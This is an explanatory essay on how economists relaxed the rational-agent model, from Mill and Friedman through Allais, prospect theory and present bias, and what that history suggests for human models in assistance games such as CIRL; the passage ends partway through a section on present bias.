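# Relaxing the rational agent: what the history of economics suggests for assistance games

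## The rational person in economics and in assistance games

Most of modern economics rests on a model of a person called the rational agent, or *homo economicus*, who has consistent preferences, uses information correctly and always picks the best available option. An assistance game is a newer model, from artificial intelligence (AI), of a machine that helps a person whose goals it does not know at the start. The machine has to infer those goals from her behavior, so its designers must assume something about how goals produce behavior. In the simplest assistance games they assume, roughly as economists did, that she knows what she wants and acts on it perfectly or with small random errors.

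Economists have spent decades replacing assumptions about the rational agent with more realistic ones and finding out which of their results still held. Work on assistance games began in the 2010s, and researchers have so far relaxed only some of the games' assumptions.

### What economists mean by rational

The word "rational" covers several assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, lists the usual ones: people have well-defined preferences and unbiased beliefs; they choose the best option given those preferences and beliefs, which takes unlimited brainpower and willpower; and their main motive is self-interest, though they may be generous to friends and family.

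Consistency means, for example, that a person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water also ranks tea above water. In the version of the model that DellaVigna (2009) sets out in *Psychology and Economics*, her preferences also stay the same over time and do not depend on how a choice is worded. DellaVigna sorts the known departures from the model into nonstandard preferences, nonstandard beliefs and nonstandard decision making. One of his cases could fit either of the first two categories. Members of three American health clubs who bought a monthly contract for about $80 went 4.4 times a month on average, and so paid $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. They may have bought the contract to push themselves to exercise, which would mean their preferences conflict over time, or they may have mistakenly believed they would go more often. The attendance figures alone fit both explanations,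 but survey answers and renewal records fit the mistaken belief better.

Self-interest is the only trait of the rational person that the mathematics does not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that a person can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners and still satisfy every requirement of the theory.

The standard way to write "picks the best option" when outcomes are uncertain is expected utility. Each outcome *o* gets a number U(*o*) for how much the person values it, and the value of an act *A* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

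EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* given *A*) × U(*o*)

The encyclopedia's example is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rational agent takes it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it at home. Anyone who wants to choose on her behalf therefore needs to know how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, as well as how she ranks them.

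### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the simplest assistance game, known as CIRL. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's behavior and infers the reward function (the scoring rule for outcomes) that it maximizes. They saw two problems with using that method unchanged. A robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function ends up trying to get coffee for itself. The method also treats the person as if she were acting alone, whereas someone who knows that a machine is learning from her has reason to demonstrate and explain.

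A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a random draw of a state of the world and a reward parameter θ, which determines what the human wants and stays fixed throughout the game. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution from which the state and θ are drawn, their common prior. In each round, both players observe the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). They then see each other's actions, and the state changes before the next round. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward, with later rounds discounted.

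The shared reward separates CIRL from the closest model in economics, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to write a contract that makes an employee serve the employer's ends. The difficulty there comes from the employee's own desires, whereas in CIRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it comes entirely from what the robot does not know. CIRL also does not need to assume self-interest, because θ can include concern for anybody.

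They also proved that the robot can play its part optimally while tracking only the current state and its probabilities over the possible values of θ. So the most important part of the game is how the robot revises those probabilities when the human acts.

### One cup of coffee

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CIRL paper's first author, used drinks to explain the idea in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk: the machine sees someone choose tea or coffee and knows which to make in future. The arithmetic is short. Let θ have two possible values, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", and let the preferred drink be worth 1 to her and the other 0. The machine starts with probabilities of 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee, perhaps because seven in ten people in the office drink tea. She picks coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she prefers coffee is now

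0.3 × C / (0.3 × C + 0.7 × T)

where C is the chance that a coffee-lover picks coffee and T the chance that a tea-lover does. These two numbers come from the human model, the machine's assumption about how a person's goals produce her behavior.

If the machine assumes a perfectly rational person, C is 1 and T is 0, so the answer is 1 and the machine is certain after a single cup.

The usual alternative is a noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, person, who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value/β). The noise level β ranges from 0, which is perfect rationality, to infinity, which is pure chance. (Many machine-learning papers use the same letter for the inverse.) With β = 1, a coffee-lover picks coffee 73 percent of the time and a tea-lover picks it 27 percent of the time, so seeing the person pick coffee raises the machine's probability that they are a coffee-lover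 only from 0.30 to 0.54.

| Assumed noise level | Probability of "prefers coffee" after one coffee | After two coffees | After a coffee, then a tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (perfectly rational) | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| β = 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| β infinite (pure chance) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

After seeing the same person choose coffee once, a machine that assumes β = 1 makes coffee the next morning, while one that assumes β = 2 makes tea. The last column shows a different problem. A perfectly rational person with a fixed taste never switches drinks, so if she does switch, her choices have probability zero under both hypotheses and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Assuming that her choices are noisy fixes this, and also makes worse mistakes less likely. If the wrong drink lowered her utility by 3 instead of 1, the machine with β = 1 would put the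 probability that she prefers coffee at 0.90 after one cup, because a tea-lover would rarely make such a large mistake.

A machine can also learn better when its model of the human includes some noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which a human steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable, and they varied how optimal the human was in the robot's model. The robot did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when the model treated her actions as pure chance, and when the model treated them as perfect, too many values of θ predicted the same route.

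### Where the formula comes from

Economists and psychologists know the noisy-choice formula as the logit rule. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose the odds of choosing *a* over *b* depend only on the difference in their values, through some increasing function ψ. With three options, the odds of *a* over *b* times the odds of *b* over *c* must equal the odds of *a* over *c*, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between *a* and *b*, and d₂ between *b* and *c*. Only exponential functions satisfy that equation, and the formula follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reaches the same formula from satisficing, the idea that people settle for an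 option that is good enough. The formula gives the distribution that assumes least about a person beyond how far short of the best option she is willing to fall.

In the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 model, every individual picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the share of people choosing each option follows the logit rule. As the unseen parts shrink to zero, the model reduces to ordinary maximization. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts McFadden, who attributed the randomness to the analyst's missing information, with psychologists, who took individual choice itself to be random.

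The formula is the same whether the noise stands for error or for something the machine cannot observe. The difference hardly matters for predicting bus ridership, but it matters a great deal for an assistant. If the noise is error, a tea-lover who takes coffee has made a mistake, and a good assistant brings her tea next time. If the noise stands for something unobserved, such as a bad night's sleep, then coffee was right that morning, and the assistant should try to learn about the sleep.

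Luce's axiom has a known weakness with near-duplicates, which Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. If coffee is offered in a red mug or a blue one, the formula counts three options, although there are only two drinks. It then predicts that everyone will choose coffee more often, so seeing someone choose it gives the machine less information. In the example above with β = 1, adding the second mug lowers the machine's probability that the person prefers coffee from 0.54 to 0.46, so the machine brews tea. *LESS is More* (2020) raises this objection for robots that watch human movement, where many paths are almost the same.

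Despite all this, researchers still use the formula. Pitis calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice in RLHF is to treat the noise level as one fixed number.

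### What the model assumes about her

The human in a CIRL game carries at least five separate idealizations:

1. She knows θ from the start.
2. θ never changes.
3. She chooses optimally, or with simple noise of the kind just described.
4. She knows how the machine will interpret what she does.
5. She is one person, with one set of goals.

Hadfield-Menell has questioned several of these. On AXRP he said that a child, or a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, has to try the drinks before her choices mean much, and he pointed to a later model, the Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit, in which the person learns her own θ over time. He thinks whether θ can be fixed depends on what it stands for. A constant θ is wrong for how someone feels from day to day but reasonable for her welfare in some deeper sense, though the link from θ to her behavior may then be very complicated. He also said that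 the game people really play with AI systems involves many people and changing goals.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested the third idealization directly in *AssistanceZero*. They trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design, and compared several models of the human player. One model, close to the noisily rational person, learned to maximize the builder's reward, with some randomness. Playing alone, it finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while human subjects finished 25 percent, and it predicted their moves poorly. A model that imitated recorded play predicted the moves far better but built too slowly, finishing 9 percent. The best all-round model kept goal-seeking but combined it with imitation, and finished 26 percent. The recordings came from only five people, so the exact figures deserve little weight,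 but the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap between 79 and 25 percent.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why more noise would not close such gaps in general. People's departures from the best choice are often systematic. For instance, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to the wording of a question. Random error around the right answer cannot represent a consistent bias in one direction.

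The fourth idealization is easy to overlook because it concerns what she knows about the machine. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much she is assumed to know. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that she likes staples and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses her 0.02 on her own turn but leads the robot to make 50 of each.

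More generally, the staples-only route is worth 92 × (1 − θ) in total and the mixed route is worth 51, so mixing is better when θ is above 41/92. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 51/92, so she should mix whenever θ is between the two. A person who acted for herself alone would mix only if θ were exactly one half. The optimal human in this game has to predict what the robot will infer from her choice, and calculate to two decimal places which choice will teach it best.

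### A simple first case

Hadfield-Menell does not claim that these models describe real people. When asked in the AXRP interview how realistic it is that the human observes θ at the outset, he answered, "Like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful." CIRL was meant as "the simplest base case of an assistance game". He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool for stating assumptions precisely and studying what follows from them, and he said that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much about catastrophic risk.

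The economist Thaler describes his field's starting point in similar terms. He thinks rational models became standard because they were the easiest to solve, and he compares them to the physics of objects in a vacuum, which students learn before they account for air. He complains that for many years economists denied that there was air, or said that it made no difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace reward learning, including CIRL, to the economists' theory of rational choice. They argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, has yet to absorb the debates about that theory.

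The comparison adds a more specific question to what these authors say, namely which theorems about assistance games would still be true if the person forgot things, changed her mind or misread the machine. A wrong model can still yield right conclusions, and economists have a long record of which conclusions held after they relaxed the assumption of rationality and which did not. Assistance games have conclusions that rest on an idealized human, including a theorem about when a machine will let a person switch it off. They are also moving beyond theory, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose to train language models using assistance games, with a second language model playing the human.

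## How economists adopted the rational agent and came to doubt it

The rational agent began as an acknowledged fiction. In an 1836 essay, the philosopher John Stuart Mill defined political economy (the older name for economics) as the study of man solely as a being who wants wealth and can judge how best to get it. Mill gave this being a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries, and left out every other motive. He wrote that no economist had ever been so absurd as to think people were really like this. He compared the method to mechanics, where a theorist works out how a body moves without friction and then allows for the friction. Anyone applying economics to a real country would likewise have to allow for the influences the theory left out, which he called disturbing causes.

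Philosophers call this Galilean idealization, a simplification that makes a problem solvable and that later work is supposed to remove. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that removing it is usually so simple. The causes a model leaves out may depend on one another and on the causes it keeps, so adding one back can change the parts that were already there. For example, adding custom or habit to a model of a person may change what the person wants, whereas adding friction to a model of a falling body just adds another force.

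Frank Knight, a Chicago economist, went further and gave the agent perfect foresight so that he could isolate the effect of its absence. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) he argued that if everybody foresaw everything, competition would push prices down to costs and leave no profit, so actual profits must come from what people cannot foresee. He also saw how strange the assumption was. In the same book he doubted that intelligence would exist at all in a world of perfect knowledge, and he later remarked that economic man treats other people as if they were slot machines.

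Other economists of the time used rational models without believing that people behaved that way. Irving Fisher, who in 1930 gave the first modern theory of saving and spending over time, told of a farmer who never mended his leaky roof because he could not stop the leak when it rained and had no leak to stop when it was dry. Thaler says economists lost this attitude after the Second World War, as economics became more mathematical. By then, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The axioms looked so reasonable that many economists also took them to describe how people actually choose.

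### Friedman's billiard player

In 1946 Richard Lester of Princeton asked business owners how they decided how much to produce and how many workers to hire. Theory held that they expanded until the cost of one more unit equaled the revenue from it. The owners' answers did not fit this theory, and Lester concluded that it was in doubt. Fritz Machlup replied that owners could reach roughly the right answer by intuition.

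Milton Friedman turned that reply into a general doctrine in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and ignore whether its assumptions are realistic. A theorist can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he plays "as if" he were solving equations, even though he isn't. Friedman argued that the same approach should work for firms, because a business that falls far short of maximum profit tends to fail, so the survivors look like maximizers however they make their decisions.

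Thaler objects that Friedman chose an expert as his example. Economic theory is supposed to cover everybody, including ordinary people saving for retirement, and even experts fall short on hard problems. Perfectly played chess games would all end the same way, but grandmasters' games end in wins for white, wins for black and draws. Almost any adult, by contrast, can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A theory that assumes people always find the best option makes no distinction between the two games, or between buying eggs and planning for retirement.

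The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a different objection in 1992. Someone buying a used car takes it for a drive, but also has a mechanic look under the hood, because the drive tests the car only on one day's roads. A theory's past predictions likewise test it only under the conditions they covered, so economists who want to know how it will do under untried conditions have to look at its assumptions. The objection matters especially for assistance games, because a machine that starts helping someone changes the conditions under which she acts.

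### Four gambles

In the same year as Friedman's essay, the French economist Maurice Allais published the first famous example of a failed prediction. He asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The table shows each option as a lottery with 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
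| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A, the certain 100 million, over B. Many of them also choose D over C, because an 11 percent chance and a 10 percent chance feel about equal and the prize in D is five times as large.

Expected utility cannot accommodate both choices. Let winning nothing have utility 0. Preferring A to B means

U(100) > 0.89 × U(100) + 0.10 × U(500), and so 0.11 × U(100) > 0.10 × U(500).

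Preferring D to C means

0.10 × U(500) > 0.11 × U(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers U assigns, so caution about risk cannot explain the pattern. The choices violate the independence axiom, which requires a person to ignore whatever two options have in common. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

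The theory still fails if we allow for random error. The noisily rational person of the last section chooses according to the difference in value between her options, and A beats B by exactly as much as C beats D. So she must pick A over B as often as she picks C over D, whatever her noise level. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a milder version of these choices. In the first pair, 82 percent took the safer option, but only 17 percent did in the second.

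Leonard Savage, the statistician who had done most to put expected utility on firm foundations, at first chose A and D himself. He then drew up the 100 tickets, saw that the last column should not matter, and changed his second choice to C. He said he had corrected an error. Allais agreed with Savage about how people choose, but thought that a sensible person could value certainty for its own sake and that the axiom was wrong.

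### From satisficing to prospect theory

In 1955 Herbert Simon criticized the model on other grounds, asking what a creature with limited knowledge and computing power could do. In his example, a person selling a house sets a price she would accept and takes the first offer that meets it. She raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. She doesn't have to list every possible buyer or work out the probabilities. Simon later called this rule satisficing, and the general idea behind it bounded rationality.

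Economists could admit all this and still use the rational agent. Thaler explains that if satisficers miss the best option by a random amount, their choices will match the predictions of maximization on average, but with more scatter. Simon's idea was also hard to turn into models. Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), a summary of a talk by Thaler and the economist Alex Imas, still lists the lack of good satisficing models as a reason nobody knows how far their predictions differ from those of maximization.

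Kahneman and Tversky answered the argument from averages by showing that mistakes lean in predictable directions. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, for instance, so most Americans think that guns kill more people by homicide than by suicide, though the suicides are nearly twice as numerous. In 1979 they proposed a replacement for expected utility as an account of what people do. Prospect theory values a gamble as

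V = Σ w(*p*) × v(*x*)

where *x* is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and *p* is its probability. The function v is steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. The weight w exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 10 percent chance of a gain counts as about 19 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 71 percent. People therefore gamble on unlikely gains and play safe with likely ones, and with losses they do the reverse. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern.

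One of their experiments, which Thaler reprints, shows how far such choices can depart from rationality. Subjects made two choices at the same time. In the first, 84 percent took a sure $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices make a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones make a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the experimenters showed another group the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

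### Anomalies and excuses

Thaler spent the late 1980s collecting such results in a column for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) defines an anomaly as a finding that economists can explain within their usual framework only with difficulty or by implausible assumptions. The title refers to the tendency for the winner of an auction to be whoever has most overestimated the item's value. Rational bidders would allow for this and bid less. But when Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students by sealed bid, the winning bids averaged $10.01, even though the students' guesses of the value averaged only $5.13.

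Economists had several replies, one of which was that people would choose properly if real money were at stake. Psychologists had found that many people choose a near-certain $10 over a long shot at $30, yet ask a higher price to sell the long shot. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested this result with real money, expecting to disprove it. Paying subjects made them attend more closely, and the reversals became more common.

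Another reply was that people would learn with practice. Thaler points out that this reply conflicts with the first, because people usually get less practice at decisions with higher stakes. A household buys milk twice a week and a home a few times in a lifetime. Practice also does not always help. Thaler and Kahneman once had business students bet on numbered chips from two equally likely envelopes, one paying $3 for a win and the other $2. About half failed to put all their bets on the $3 envelope. Over nine more rounds, with winners paid in cash on the spot, one of these students switched to betting only on the $3 envelope, and one student who had started out betting that way stopped.

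The reply that markets correct individual mistakes needs more room, and a later section takes it up.

### One theory with two jobs

Behavioral economics won a place in the best journals and departments, partly by moving out of the laboratory. In one study in the Markus' Academy summary, professional fund managers bought stocks that did better than random alternatives, but they would have done better selling holdings at random than selling the ones they picked. The rational model nonetheless remained standard. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *The Winner's Curse*, an updated collection of the columns, say that economics has had no paradigm shift, and the core textbooks have changed little.

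Convenience explains some of this, because economists could add loss aversion or impatience to an ordinary model as one extra parameter, a method the next section examines. Thaler gives a deeper reason, which goes back to Savage and Allais. Economists had been using one theory both to work out the best choice and to predict the actual one. He thinks they should keep expected utility for the first purpose, which it serves very well, and use theories built from evidence, like prospect theory, for the second. Economists need some standard of the right choice before they can call any choice a mistake.

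Thaler's division doesn't settle who sets the standard. It follows Savage, but Allais would have said that people who prefer A and D need no correcting. The division also exposes a difficulty in assistance games. In CIRL, one reward function defines what would be good for the person and is also used, through the human model, to predict what she will do. A machine that observes her choosing A and D has to decide whether to revise its model of her behavior or its estimate of what is good for her.

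### How the findings have held up

Since the early 2010s, psychologists have found that many well-known results in their field fail to replicate. Thaler and Imas therefore reran the main experiments behind their chapters with online participants, and posted the instructions so that others could do the same. They found no sign of a replication crisis among these topics, though they helped build the field they are judging. Imas has not seen a classic result fail in nearly ten years of repeating the experiments with his classes. In *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an excerpt published by Chicago Booth, they add that the size of the effects varies a good deal between settings.

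Outsiders' results also support the central findings. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They found the original pattern on 94 percent of the items, though it was often weaker. The choices were hypothetical, as in 1979, so the study shows that people's answers are stable but not what they do with their own money. Researchers also still find framing effects, in which people avoid risk when a problem describes gains and take risks when it describes the same outcomes as losses. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) traced part of the effect to incomplete wording. A 2026 follow-up with 1,697 Americans still found the effect among those given complete descriptions.

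Newer additions to prospect theory are less secure. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Marzilli Ericson and Fuster (2011) reported that people value an item more when they expect to end up with it, which would explain where reference points come from. The result did not replicate in 2016, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and confirmed 11. A machine that relied on prospect theory would need to know each person's reference point, which is one of the parts of the theory economists understand least.

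### Gambles without risk

Economists who accept this pattern in people's choices have recently disputed its cause. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described gambles to his subjects as sets of 100 boxes. In one gamble, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing, and the subject would receive the contents of a box opened at random. He then offered a "mirror" of the same gamble, which paid the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, with certainty. The mirror carries no risk, so valuing it at anything but $22.50 is an error. Across 673 subjects, people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the same fourfold pattern as gambles, and those who did so most with mirrors also did so most with gambles. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call attitudes to risk is a response to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

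Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the subjects made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of subjects valued some worse gamble above a better one, against about 3 percent in earlier studies. He also showed how inattention could produce the same fourfold pattern. The right value for a 10 percent share of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the answer scale, so careless answers are mostly too high. For a 90 percent share, the right value is near the top, so they are mostly too low.

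In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the check questions were meant to teach and that subjects' errors fell quickly as they worked through them. Even the subjects who made no errors misvalued mirrors on average, and about three quarters of the misvaluations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. Neither figure is conclusive, because a careless minority can move the average without moving the median, and a subject answering at random between $0 and $25 would also err in that direction 90 percent of the time on the 10 percent mirror and 75 percent of the time on the 25 percent mirror. A simple choice between two options is a better test, because random answers push the result toward an even split. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such an experiment, and Data Colada reports that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with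 likely ones when facing gambles, but not when facing mirrors. The pattern is therefore secure for real gambles but still in doubt for mirrors.

Peter Wakker, a leading theorist of prospect theory, thinks readers drew the wrong lesson even if Oprea's data are sound. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky had called the consequences of their theory "normatively unacceptable" and had derived it from general habits of perception, such as noticing changes more than levels. On that view, finding the pattern without risk supports their theory. Oprea has since written, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, that it is "not quite right" to say his paper rejects prospect theory. It is still unresolved whether a person's caution about a gamble reflects her preferences or a miscalculation, and an assistant that chooses on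 her behalf would act differently in the two cases.

### Repair or patchwork

Theorists have already begun to build difficulty into the old formula. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) takes expected utility and subtracts a cost that depends only on how the probabilities are divided up:

V(*P*) = Σ P(*x*) × u(*x*) − c(*P*)

A complexity penalty of this kind could produce Allais's pattern. Gamble A has one possible outcome and B has three, so the penalty is larger for B, while C and D have two outcomes each. But a theorist who is free to add a new term after every failure can fit any behavior, so economists need a way to tell a real improvement from an ad hoc fix.

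In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for whether a change to a scientific theory counts as progress. He observed that scientists rarely give up a central theory when a prediction fails, and instead change some supporting assumption. The change counts as progress if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

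Prospect theory partly succeeds at explaining behavior beyond the gambles it was built for. Kahneman and Tversky included loss aversion to explain choices between gambles, and in 1980 Thaler used it to predict that in ordinary trade people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, he, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch gave mugs to half of a group of 44 people and let them trade. If owning a mug made no difference to how much people valued it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each round. The theory's account of investors is weaker. In 1985 Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman used it to predict that investors sell winning stocks too early and keep losing ones too long, and Terrance Odean found this pattern in 10,000 brokerage accounts. But Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong showed mathematically in 2009 that the theory often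 implies the opposite.

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2010 that most behavioral economics adds parameters to the old model's utility function and still assumes that people maximize it, even though this calculation is harder than the one people supposedly couldn't do. Extra parameters also make a model fit past data better whether or not it is true. Gigerenzer's alternative is to model the steps that people go through. In his priority heuristic, published with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig in 2006, a person compares the worst outcomes of two gambles and takes the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise she compares the chances of those worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the lower chance if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If neither difference is large enough, she takes the gamble with the larger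 top prize.

The heuristic accounts for the choices in Allais's gambles without any adjustable parameters. The worst outcome is 100 million in A and nothing in B, a gap well above the threshold of 50 million, so she takes A. The worst outcome in both C and D is nothing, and its chances are nearly equal at 89 and 90 percent, so she goes by the top prize and takes D. Later experiments, including several by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, found many other choices that the heuristic gets wrong, and it has not displaced prospect theory. The complaint about method still holds, because a formula can match choices closely but misdescribe how people reach them, and then it may fail once the choices are presented differently.

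Berg and Gigerenzer would class the complexity cost as another patch. By Lakatos's test it is worth considering, because it makes a prediction that experimenters can check. Two gambles that divide up the probabilities in the same way carry the same cost, so a person must rank them exactly as expected utility theory says.

Lakatos was concerned with whether a theory deserves to be kept. Two narrower questions are more useful for applying the economic record to assistance games: whether the idealized model helped researchers correct it, and whether its conclusion survived the correction. The answers can differ, as they did for expected utility. The theory implied exactly which change in the prizes should make no difference to people's choices, so Allais knew where to look for a failure. But its conclusion that people ignore what two options have in common turned out to be false of most people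 who were asked, though Savage kept it as advice. In an assistance game, the first question is whether the model of a perfectly or noisily rational human helps researchers find where real people depart from it, and the second is whether a theorem proved for that human still holds once those departures are included.

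## Relaxing an assumption: adding a parameter or rebuilding the model

Economists who want to replace the rational agent with someone more realistic can add a parameter to the old model or build a different one. With a parameter, one value gives back the rational agent and other values give a person with some known weakness. Economists can then move away from rationality a little at a time and see where an old conclusion starts to fail, whereas a rebuilt model may have no counterpart to that conclusion.

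### Rabin's recipe

Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, advised economists to add each psychological assumption to an existing model as a new parameter. The new model should be a nested extension, meaning that one value of the parameter gives back the old theory. It should also be portable, meaning that it makes a prediction wherever the old theory made one. If a theorist introduces a bias to explain gym attendance, the same bias must also apply to smoking and saving, which makes it harder to invent a new bias each time the model fails.

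Rabin's two criteria for a good extension are power and scope. A model has power if its predictions are sharp enough for evidence to contradict them, and scope if it covers many situations. The claim that people make mistakes applies to every situation but has little power, because it predicts almost nothing. Prospect theory is only partly portable to new situations, because someone has to specify a reference point before it can predict anything.

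Rabin (2013), in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*, argued against economists who wanted to give up optimization altogether, replying that it describes many of the known limits on rationality quite well. A person who always puts things off, for example, may be choosing the best option each day by a standard that shifts from one day to the next.

### A plan that reverses itself

That person is the subject of perhaps the most widely used behavioral model, as DellaVigna (2018), in *Structural Behavioral Economics*, describes it. In the standard model of choice over time, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor δ for each day she has to wait. Present bias adds a second factor, k, which applies equally to everything after today:

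U = u(today) + k × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …]

Economists usually write β for k. When k is 1, the formula is the standard one, and when k is below 1, today gets extra weight.

Suppose a person who takes an exercise class on Tuesday loses 6 units of utility from the effort and gains 8 from better health starting on Wednesday. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1.

| Value of going to Tuesday's class | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
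|---|---|---|
| As she sees it on Monday | −6 + 8 = 2 | 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = 1 |
| As she sees it on Tuesday | −6 + 8 = 2 | −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 |

When k is 0.5, she plans on Monday to go to the class, but on Tuesday she stays home. She changes her mind because the effort is now immediate, not because she has learned anything new about the class. With these payoffs, her plan reverses whenever k is below 0.75.

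A lower δ could produce the same behavior only by making the agent absurdly impatient over long periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man, Johnny, who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If δ alone explained this, his daily δ would be 0.99, and a day one year away would count for 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6 percent, of today. Nobody cares 40 times as much about today as about a day next year. Setting k to 0.99 and δ very close to 1 makes Johnny slightly impatient but keeps his long-term plans sensible.

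The formula does not specify whether she foresees the reversal. A sophisticated person knows on Monday that she will want to stay home and would gladly agree to an on-the-spot fine of, say, 3 for missing the class, since that would get her there, whereas a naive person sees no need for one.

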